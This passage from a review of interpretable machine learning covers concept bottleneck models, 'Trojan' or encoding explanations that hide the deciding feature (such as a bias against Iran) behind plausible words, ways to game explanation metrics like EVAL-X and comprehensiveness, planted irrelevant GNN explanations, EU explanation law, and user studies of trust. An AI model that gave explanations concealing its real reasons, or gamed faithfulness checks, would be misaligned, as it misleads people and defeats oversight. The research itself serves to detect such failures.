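The model with a quarter of its labels wrong illustrates the harmless case, although it doesn't strictly meet the condition. If the wrong labels are chosen at random, a concept that is present has an average label of 0.75 instead of 1, and an absent one has 0.25 instead of 0, so the errors depend on the concept. But they only make the model less confident and leave its predictions on the correct side of 0.5, which explains why 98% of its concepts were right.

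Schmalwasser and colleagues propose detecting patterns in the errors by measuring how the errors correlate with the latent numbers. The average correlations were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and they conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. Yet its model was by far the worst with the fixed rule, so the correlation evidently can't rank labellers by itself. Measuring it also requires true labels, which designers lack.

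### Smaller bottlenecks in a tree

Wang and Paschke divide up the concepts instead of limiting the weights. Their Concept Flow Model arranges the classes in a tree, grouping those whose pictures CLIP places close together, and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. To recognise a cat in a picture, the model first separates animals from vehicles using features such as fur texture, then narrows the choice to domesticated animals, and finally picks the cat. An ordinary CBM used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for the same picture. In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch and have no weight in the decisions leading from "animal" to "cat".

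The tree also makes random concepts less useful. To keep the classes separable, a flat model needs a number of random concepts roughly proportional to $d$. A tree with $m$ branching points needs about that many at each one, so $m$ times as many in total. The experiments used trees with four branching points and gave both kinds of model the same total number of concepts.

| Dataset | Flat, random concepts | Flat, real concepts | Tree, random concepts | Tree, real concepts |
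|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

The flat model in the table is LaBo, which uses concepts proposed by a language model. On CIFAR-10, replacing random phrases with real concepts raises LaBo's accuracy by only 1.7 points but the tree's by 15.1. The tree is slightly more accurate than LaBo on four of the five datasets and practically equal on the fifth, with far fewer effective concepts per class (7 instead of 58 on CIFAR-10).

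Wang and Paschke summarise such comparisons by dividing the accuracy gained from real concepts by the accuracy with random ones. On CIFAR-10 this gives 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo. The tree scores higher mostly because it does worse with random concepts, not because it does better with real ones. This is still progress, because its accuracy depends more on having suitable concepts.

But the tree offers little protection against irrelevant concepts. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reaches 64.9% accuracy with phrases picked from a dictionary, only 5.9 points less than with real concepts. When Wang and Paschke gave each branching point as many random concepts as the whole flat model had, the tree's advantage disappeared. Even when the tree follows the right path, the concepts along it can be false. The explanation for one belted kingfisher included "orange streaks" that weren't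 in the picture, probably because CLIP compares a phrase with the whole picture rather than a particular region.

### Controls for an accuracy claim

Designers of a concept model should at least report its accuracy next to that of the same model with random concepts. The random version needs the same number of concepts, the same limit on weights and the same labelling procedure. Random phrases exposed the fault in VLG-CBM's labels. The untrained random layer that Srivastava and colleagues used for comparison could not have exposed it, because that layer never uses the labels.

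An equivalent control for prototype networks would replace the prototypes with patches of unrelated objects, refit the last layer and report the new accuracy. Based on the figures for ProtoViT with a CaiT backbone, the original bird prototypes could account for only 1.5 points of accuracy.

The size of the accuracy gap between real and irrelevant concepts doesn't prove whether the real ones are right or wrong. In the experiment with artificial shapes, there was no gap even though one model had perfect concepts, because the model trained on abstract patterns also labelled every picture correctly. A large gap may arise because real bird terms give CLIP more useful directions for separating birds than dictionary phrases do, even if the model assigns "orange streaks" to a bird that has none.

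A stricter test predicts the label from the concept scores with a rule fixed in advance, so the last layer can't adapt to faulty scores. This is practical where experts can state how concepts determine the label, or where researchers can learn the rule from a sample of the task's own pictures with reliable concept labels. They can also use that sample to check the concept scores directly, as long as they count present and absent concepts separately.

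## Can an explanation meet a metric or a legal requirement without explaining?

A model can predict accurately from random concepts if it combines enough of them. A model that selects its own evidence can predict accurately from a single irrelevant word.

Such a model has two parts. The selector takes a whole film review as input and picks out a few words, which are the explanation. The predictor receives only those words, in their original positions with the rest blanked out, and labels the review positive or negative.

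Suppose the selector shows the first word of every review it classifies as positive and the last word of every review it classifies as negative. For "The plot is thin, but I loved every minute", it shows "The". The predictor learns that a visible first word means "positive" and a visible last word means "negative", so it makes no mistakes if the selector makes none.

Someone who reads "The" learns nothing about why the review is positive, even though the explanation looks ideal because it is one word long, the predictor used nothing else, and the label follows from it. The selector, an ordinary opaque network, made the decision and encoded the label in its choice of word, so the word's meaning is irrelevant.

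### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. A selector could also signal the class without using position, for example by showing commas for one class and full stops for another.

They tested whether real models allow such codes by training a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On news articles with four topics, where guessing gives 25%, the classifier was right 41.4% and 42.4% of the time for two models whose halves are trained together. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, it was right 69.1% of the time for one of these models.

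The positions therefore contain information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictors use it. Some of that information may just reflect how the articles are written, since those on one topic may have their most informative words nearer the start. The classifier also beat guessing on a third model, FRESH, which trains its two halves separately, scoring 35.4% on the news articles and 54.2% on the film reviews.

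A reader would at least notice that "The" is a strange reason. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a case where the explanation looks normal. An invented review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the viewer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it has also learned to select words that people would highlight, and people avoid giving a country as a reason. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which also classifies the review as negative. The explanation is plausible but hides the bias against Iran that determined the classification.

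To fix this, they propose reversing the order. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then looks for words that support this label, and the software checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. However, the prediction no longer depends on the explanation, so the model loses the property that made it intrinsically interpretable. The selector could also still pick "disappointed" and pass the check when "Iran" decided the label. The check guarantees only that the words support the label, but most readers would assume it guarantees more.

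### Why training permits it

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can favour these codes, because it rewards the two halves together for correct labels and usually penalises the number of selected features. They proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature per input. With handwritten digits, for example, ten of the 784 pixels can each stand for one digit. Showing the relevant strokes would take more pixels and increase the penalty.

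One such model, L2X, identified digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, which was often just part of the background.

To detect this, Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X. It trains a separate evaluator on inputs with randomly hidden features:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{r}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid m(x,r))\big].$$

Here $r$ keeps each feature with probability one half, $m(x,r)$ is the input $x$ with the other features hidden, and $q_\eta$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to the true label $y$. Because the visible features are chosen at random, their pattern carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code and can learn only from the visible values. The test then gives the evaluator the features that the selector chose. If it saw only "The" at the start of a review, it could do little better than guess.

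Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, a model whose own predictor learns from random selections in this way. BASE-X is the same model with joint training.

| Model, handwritten digits | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's pixel is almost worthless as evidence, even though all four explainers look good in the first column. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X shows that joint training causes much of the problem. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to guessing.

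### What counts as encoding?

A selector can also hide a feature that determines which other features are relevant. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If the patient's blood level of troponin, which indicates heart damage, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best predictor. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray is more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and show the relevant image without the blood test, so the reader sees real evidence but doesn't learn why that image was the relevant one.

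Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover both cases with one definition. Let $e(x)$ be the set of features that the selector shows for an input $x$. An explanation is encoding if, for some set $v$ with values $a$ that it actually shows,

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\;e(x)=v)\;\neq\;P(y\mid x_v=a).$$

The right side is what the shown values reveal about the label, and the left side adds the fact that the selector picked them. In the opening example, if half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive, the right side is 50%. The left side is 100% because the selector shows the first word only for positive reviews. An explanation that always shows the first word is not encoding but is still useless, so the definition rules out hidden information but doesn't guarantee that an explanation is helpful.

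By this definition, EVAL-X can score an encoding explanation higher than a non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues use three yes-or-no features, each set by a fair coin flip, which can stand for the blood test and the two images. The outcome matches the relevant image 90% of the time and is unrelated to the other. An encoding selector always shows the relevant image. The evaluator has no information about which image is relevant, so it gives the outcome suggested by either one a probability of only 70% (the average of 90% and 50%). It still predicts that outcome, and is right 90% of the time. A non-encoding explanation of the same length, such as always showing the heart scan, gives correct predictions only 70% of the time.

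Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode. But in this example, reaching that score requires two features, so an explanation limited to one can't reach it. Such limits are common because people want short explanations. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to avoid encoding, but it still encoded under such a limit. Puli and colleagues tested it on artificial pictures in which a colour determined which of two animals set the label, and let it show only one patch. It showed the relevant animal and hid the colour every time.

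Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\big].$$

$E_v$ records whether the selector chose the set $v$, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much information that choice adds about the label. In the example with three features, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation at −0.44 and the non-encoding one at −0.61, measured in log probabilities. The choice of image adds about 0.10 units of information, so with the weight $\alpha=20$ that Puli and colleagues used, the encoding explanation's score drops to about −2.5, while the other stays at −0.61.

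The test requires a second learned model to estimate the penalty, and multiplies any error in that estimate by 20. The proof guarantees only that a large enough $\alpha$ exists for any given pair of explanations, so a designer can't be sure 20 is enough.

Puli and colleagues also applied it to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They wrote reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. The model had to judge the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases it listed the right adjective but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied, so the explanation would look sensible to a reader but be incomplete.

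### Scores based on deletion

The commonest tests delete words and watch the model's confidence. Let $f(\hat y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted label $\hat y$ for a text $x$, let $\hat e$ be the explanation, and let $x\setminus\hat e$ be the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(\hat y\mid x)-f(\hat y\mid x\setminus\hat e),$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(\hat y\mid\hat e)-f(\hat y\mid x).$$

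Higher is better for both, though the original definition of sufficiency has the opposite sign. Sufficiency here is only a difference in confidence, so a high value, unlike a sufficient explanation, doesn't guarantee the label.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that these scores can easily rise without any improvement in the explanation. Their paper, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, is named after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In their example, a model is 70% confident that a short review is positive. Without the highlighted words its confidence is 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the model's confidence instead fell to zero whenever words were missing, the score would be 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the maximum, even though every prediction and explanation for a complete review would be unchanged.

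Hsia and colleagues achieved this by adding a detector in front of an existing model. The detector recognises whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had them removed. Complete texts go to the original model. The software outputs full confidence in the predicted label when it receives only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when it receives the text without them. The table shows results for film reviews, where each explanation was the 10% of words that a post-hoc method ranked highest.

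| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sum of both scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18, 0.89 | 0.07, 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | 0.18, 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | 0.37, 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.05, 0.77 |

The sum can't exceed 1. After the manipulation, randomly chosen words score about twice as high as the best genuine method did before it. The model's score for classifying reviews stays at 92.4.

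Such a detector would have to be built deliberately, but a milder version can arise by accident, because a network that has never seen text with words removed may lose confidence on it whichever words are missing. It is therefore risky to compare two models by these scores. They are safer for comparing two explanations of the same unmanipulated model, particularly if the designer also reports the score for random words. Before the manipulation, random words scored close to zero here, so LIME's 0.38 did reflect which words it chose.

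An older test, ROAR, retrains the model on the reduced inputs so that they are no longer unusual to it. But Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give an encoding explanation the best possible score. In the two-image example, removing the relevant image leaves nothing that predicts the outcome, so the explanation looks complete even though it omits the blood test.

Researchers still use deletion because real tasks rarely come with a list of the features that matter, according to *Attribution Through the Decoder* (November 2026). The paper adds artificial tasks with known answers. In one, the two halves of a picture pass through separate branches of the network and one half provably can't affect the prediction, so any importance assigned to that half is a mistake. A method can pass this test and still fail on a network without separate branches.

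### Gaming EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues also found two ways to pass EVAL-X with explanations built from the predicted label alone. The first counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, then, after the model has predicted a label, shows the words in the review that most favour that label. With ten such words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, and with 100 it was 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the model. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of up to 10% as a pass.

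In the second method, the software tries different words until one makes the evaluator give the desired label. Someone without access to the evaluator can train copies of it, because its training method is public. When four copies voted on the label, explanations of 50 words or more passed.

These explanations are better than "The". If a review contains both "wonderful" and "dull", the first method shows "wonderful" when the prediction is positive, and that word is evidence for the label. But it would show the same word even if the model had relied on the director's name. EVAL-X measures how well the shown words support the label. It never runs the model it is supposed to check, so it can't show why that model chose the label.

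### Self-explaining graph networks

The same weakness appears in networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A self-explaining graph network has a selector that picks out part of the graph and a classifier that uses only this part. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) write that most current methods for explaining graph networks optimise only a fidelity score and the size of the explanation.

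*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under idealised conditions including perfect accuracy, several popular GNN designs reach their training optimum exactly when each explanation is the smallest part of the graph that receives the same label on its own.

Suppose the task is to say whether a graph has any edge, and the graph is a triangle. One edge is enough for "yes", so the explanation is a single edge. Azzolin and colleagues measure faithfulness as the harmonic mean of two scores, sufficiency and necessity. Necessity is high if changing the explanation often changes the label. Changing this edge never changes the label, because the other two edges remain, so necessity is zero and the harmonic mean is zero too.

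The example shows a problem with the score as much as with the explanation. One edge is enough to guarantee the answer, yet an explanation would have to contain every edge to score above zero, which would be absurd for a large graph.

In their other, more damaging example, a second network classifies graphs by whether every node has a neighbour. For the triangle, its smallest explanation is also a single edge, since both ends of that edge have a neighbour. The two networks follow different rules but give identical explanations whenever they agree on a label. For the second network, one edge doesn't guarantee the answer, because adding an isolated node would change it. An explanation that guarantees the answer can grow with the graph, and finding it may require checking every subgraph.

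A year later, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) described irrelevant explanations in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. In their example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then shows the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. This is the first-word trick again, and they prove that several published designs can reach their training optimum with it.

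They also planted such explanations by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the chosen nodes. The networks learned to explain digits by background pixels and sentences by punctuation. On a dataset of molecules, one design's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. In 11 of 12 combinations of design and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score above 92%.

Irrelevant explanations also appeared without any such term when Azzolin and colleagues tuned the networks to give short explanations. One design classified digits with 86.8% accuracy but highlighted the background. Another labelled sentences with 82.5% accuracy but highlighted punctuation and common small words. A different design correctly highlighted the digit, and one highlighted emotional words in the sentences. Designers can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its explanations are relevant.

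### Rerunning the whole model

Changing the rest of the review easily exposes the first-word trick. If someone keeps "The" and deletes "loved", the selector may classify the review as negative, which would show that "The" was not enough to produce the label. The check works because it reruns the selector as well as the predictor.

Azzolin and colleagues turn this into a test called EST. For a network $f$, a graph $G$ and an explanation $R$, it looks for the largest change in the output over all graphs between the two:

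$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference. They ran it on the networks with planted explanations, trying 50 variants of each graph. A perfect test would reject every explanation. The table shows the range over three designs, together with two older tests. One of these deletes everything outside the explanation, and the other replaces it with material from another graph.

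| Data | Delete the rest | Replace the rest | EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Sentences | 8–51% | 7–14% | 49–62% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Digits | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |

EST is the most reliable of the three, but it still accepts about half of the worthless explanations in the first two rows. Testing more variants raised the rejection rate to about 65%. Testing every variant is rarely possible, because a graph with 30 nodes outside the explanation has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, ways to keep or remove those nodes.

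The test also rejects some good explanations, because a partly deleted graph may look so unusual that the network changes its answer for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider trusting a bad explanation worse than rejecting a good one.

An explanation can also pass EST by including the entire input. One network returned whole sentences as its explanations, and EST rejected none of them. The test therefore needs a limit on explanation length. A short explanation that passes on every variant would be hard to fake, because it would have to determine the label across all of them.

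Checks that need less computation miss more. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes one that feeds the explanation back into the network to see whether it is selected again. Existing networks often fail, mostly because they treat unimportant edges differently the second time. But the green node would pass, because when the selector is given that node alone, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes, which is a tie, and selects green again.

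### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions and to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, if an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

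The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 refers to the same list of uses, so it will probably have little effect before 2 December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer "to understand and challenge the automated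 decision".

The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

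Suppose a credit model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but its selector shows "two late payments". She did make those late payments, and the explanation is short and clear, so it appears to meet the requirements of Article 86 and the Court. It should still fail, because the late payments weren't the reason for the rejection, and she can't challenge a reason she never sees. But none of these rules prescribes a test for faithfulness, and the applicant has no way to discover the problem. If the company also had to say what would have happened without the late payments, someone with access to the model could rerun it without them and find that it still rejects her.

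Companies may have a motive to leave such an explanation uncorrected. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the giver and receiver of an explanation often have opposed interests. Many different post-hoc explanations fit the same decision, so a company can choose the one that suits it. Their argument covers only post-hoc explanations, and a built-in explanation removes that choice after training. But the planted explanations in graph networks show that whoever controls the training can choose the explanation then. To detect this, an inspector needs to run the complete model on altered inputs, whereas the applicant receives only one explanation of one decision.

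## Can people understand these explanations and notice errors with them?

Most people who receive an explanation can't rerun the model and have to rely on their own judgement. An explanation helps them if it leads them to accept correct predictions more often and wrong ones less often. If it makes every prediction more convincing, it also makes the model's mistakes harder to catch.

### Believing wrong predictions

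Kim, Meister and colleagues (*HIVE*, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with Grad-CAM and BagNet, two methods that produce heat maps. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet is built to be interpretable and adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the image.

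In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a single prediction and its explanation, then judged whether the prediction was right. The display didn't include species names, so knowing about birds didn't help.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
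| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea and overlook evidence against it. Someone shown two birds' wings as a match will look for similarities, and two birds' wings are usually similar in some way.

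The experiment doesn't prove that the explanations caused people to believe wrong predictions, because no group judged predictions without them. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. A person guessing at random would believe half of the wrong predictions, and ProtoPNet's 53.6% is within the margin of error of that. The last column is more informative, because it shows that ProtoPNet's explanations gave people some ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, while Grad-CAM's and ProtoTree's gave them almost none.

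The ranking changed when Kim and colleagues showed participants four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and asked which was right. This design reduces confirmation bias because people have to compare the explanations. On photographs the model had classified correctly, participants chose the right answer 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. On photographs the model had got wrong, Grad-CAM's figure fell to 26.4%. That test did not include the prototype networks.

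The participants saw much simpler explanations than these networks produce. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues showed the matching patches without the scores and weights. ProtoTree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in a trial run. Participants therefore saw the model's path and made only the last two decisions. Even with these simplifications, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM ones. A list of prototypes that determines a ProtoPNet prediction on CUB has hundreds of entries, so it would take far longer to read.

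The comparisons between patches were a more likely cause of the difficulty than the tree diagrams, since participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly. People's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no statistically significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues needed crafted noise or compressed pictures to show that a network's similarity scores can differ from people's judgments, but here the difference appeared in ordinary photographs.

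People still liked having explanations. Participants said that a model without them would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars, where a false sense of security would do the most harm.

### Six radiologists

Online workers judging unfamiliar birds may be easy to persuade. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists at a German university hospital to assess 36 lung nodules on CT images with the help of a model called Proto-Caps. Four of the radiologists had more than nine years of experience. Proto-Caps scores features such as roundness and edge sharpness, and finds an example picture for each feature.

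For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another third they also saw the feature scores, and for the rest they saw the scores and the example pictures. The model was wrong on half of the nodules in each group.

When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy improved as they were given more explanation. When it was wrong, feature scores made little difference, but adding the example pictures lowered their accuracy. Their confidence in the model's wrong outputs tended to rise with the amount of explanation, while their confidence in its correct outputs hardly changed. Five of the six still said the feature scores had helped them assess malignancy.

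This is weak evidence by itself. Six radiologists each judged six wrong outputs with each display, making only 36 judgements per display. The displays were also used with different nodules, so harder cases may explain some of the difference. The radiologists saw only a single flat image of each nodule, without the patient's history or the three-dimensional view they normally use. Gallée and colleagues suggest this made them less confident and so easier to influence. But the pattern fits the one found with birds, and these radiologists assess lung nodules regularly.

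### An apartment with three bathrooms

When people miss a prototype network's errors, it is hard to know whether this is because the model is complicated or because explanations don't help much with catching errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model simple enough to separate the two causes. In four experiments, 3,800 people worked with a linear formula for the price of an apartment in New York.

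Some participants saw a version of the model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Only half of the participants could see the formula. The versions gave the same price for every apartment but one, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

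People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so in this sense they understood it. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds \$350,000 for each bathroom and doesn't use the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula, including the \$350,000 figure, gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

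The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and two more experiments support this. In one, participants made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the other, the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared for participants who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual.

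So people could correct the mistake once they noticed the strange combination, but a readable model did not lead them to notice it. This is somewhat encouraging, because asking for an estimate in advance and flagging unusual cases both take little effort. But software can flag only the cases it recognises as unusual, and the explanation doesn't help it recognise them.

### How many concepts can a person use?

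People shown a formula with eight features were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Concept models usually have many more features. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how people cope with longer lists, using 125 online workers and a model that names the scene in a photograph.

The explanations had the same form as those of a CBM with a linear label predictor, but Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted them to an ordinary network that was already trained. Each concept had a weight for each scene. In one example, a bed added 4.2 to the total for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracted 1.5. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a picture, and the software added up the weights for four possible scenes. They then said which scene they thought the model had predicted. Another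 group got ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

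For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the ticked concepts gave the highest total to the scene the model had predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the true concepts led to the model's prediction, so a person who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. People scored more than a third below that because they overlooked concepts or ticked the wrong ones. Longer lists didn't make the final answers worse, but they took much more time. With about 30 people in each group, the advantage over example pictures is too small to rely on.

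Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked participants how many concepts they would like, after showing them that longer lists match the model's predictions more often. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. From this they derive an upper limit of 32. The limit is based more on people's preferences than on a point where their performance collapsed, and a radiologist who knows the signs of a disease could perhaps handle more. But with 32 concepts, people already missed over 40% of those in the picture, so the limit is hardly too strict for the general public.

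A label-free CBM can have over a hundred times as many concepts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) used 4,505 for ImageNet and 211 for CUB. But it limited the label predictor to 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so the total for "lemon" depends on about as many concepts as people in the other study would accept. To see why "lemon" scored higher than "orange", a reader needs the concepts for both, which may be twice as many, and there are 998 other classes to compare.

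### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Designers can limit the weights, as Srivastava and colleagues did when they proposed five concepts per class, or reduce the vocabulary itself. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, do the second. Their method, AnyBottle, starts with thousands of candidate concepts that a sparse autoencoder has found in a network's latent space, and an ordinary classifier that serves as a teacher. It then adds concepts one at a time:

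1. It imitates the teacher's outputs as well as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. The remaining error is $R$.
2. It takes the inputs with the largest errors and finds the regions that the teacher relies on but the current concepts don't.
3. Among the candidates that are active in those regions, it adds the concept $j$ with the highest score

$$s_j=\frac{\|c_j^{\top}R\|}{\|c_j\|},$$

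where $c_j$ lists how active the concept is on each training input. The score is high if the concept is active on the inputs where the imitation goes wrong in the same direction.

The order of the concepts also matters afterwards. While training the final model, Stammer and colleagues repeatedly switch off every concept after a random position in the list. The model learns to predict from the first few alone, so it can stop early on an easy picture. In their examples, it was 90% confident that one picture showed a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to be 95% confident that another showed a polar bear.

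Across six image datasets, AnyBottle kept 145 concepts on average and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. On three of the datasets, with 10 to 20 classes each, it reached 90% of its full accuracy with its first 27 concepts or fewer. On skin lesions, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%, though it only had to distinguish seven diagnoses. None of the datasets had more than 102 classes, so these concept counts can't be compared directly with the 4,505 concepts for ImageNet's thousand classes.

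A short list of concepts also reproduces the teacher's faults. If the teacher recognises a disease by a ruler in the photograph, AnyBottle will pick a concept for the ruler. Stammer and colleagues expect people to spot such a shortcut more easily among a few dozen concepts than among thousands. That is plausible, but the formulas in the apartment experiments had at most eight features, and people who could read them still corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

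### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs more fairly, with only six concepts and two possible answers. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts included time pressure and a request to open an attachment. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest and a white throat.

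Each participant judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Some had no help, and some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a final group could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the answer changed. Participants did not learn whether their own answers were right.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
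|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The model alone was right 80% of the time. In both studies, people who saw the concepts did clearly better than people without help. But most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer, and the further gain from the concepts was too small to be statistically significant.

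The concepts did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer were right on 55% of them, compared with 68% for people who also saw fixed concepts. An explanation should have this effect, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

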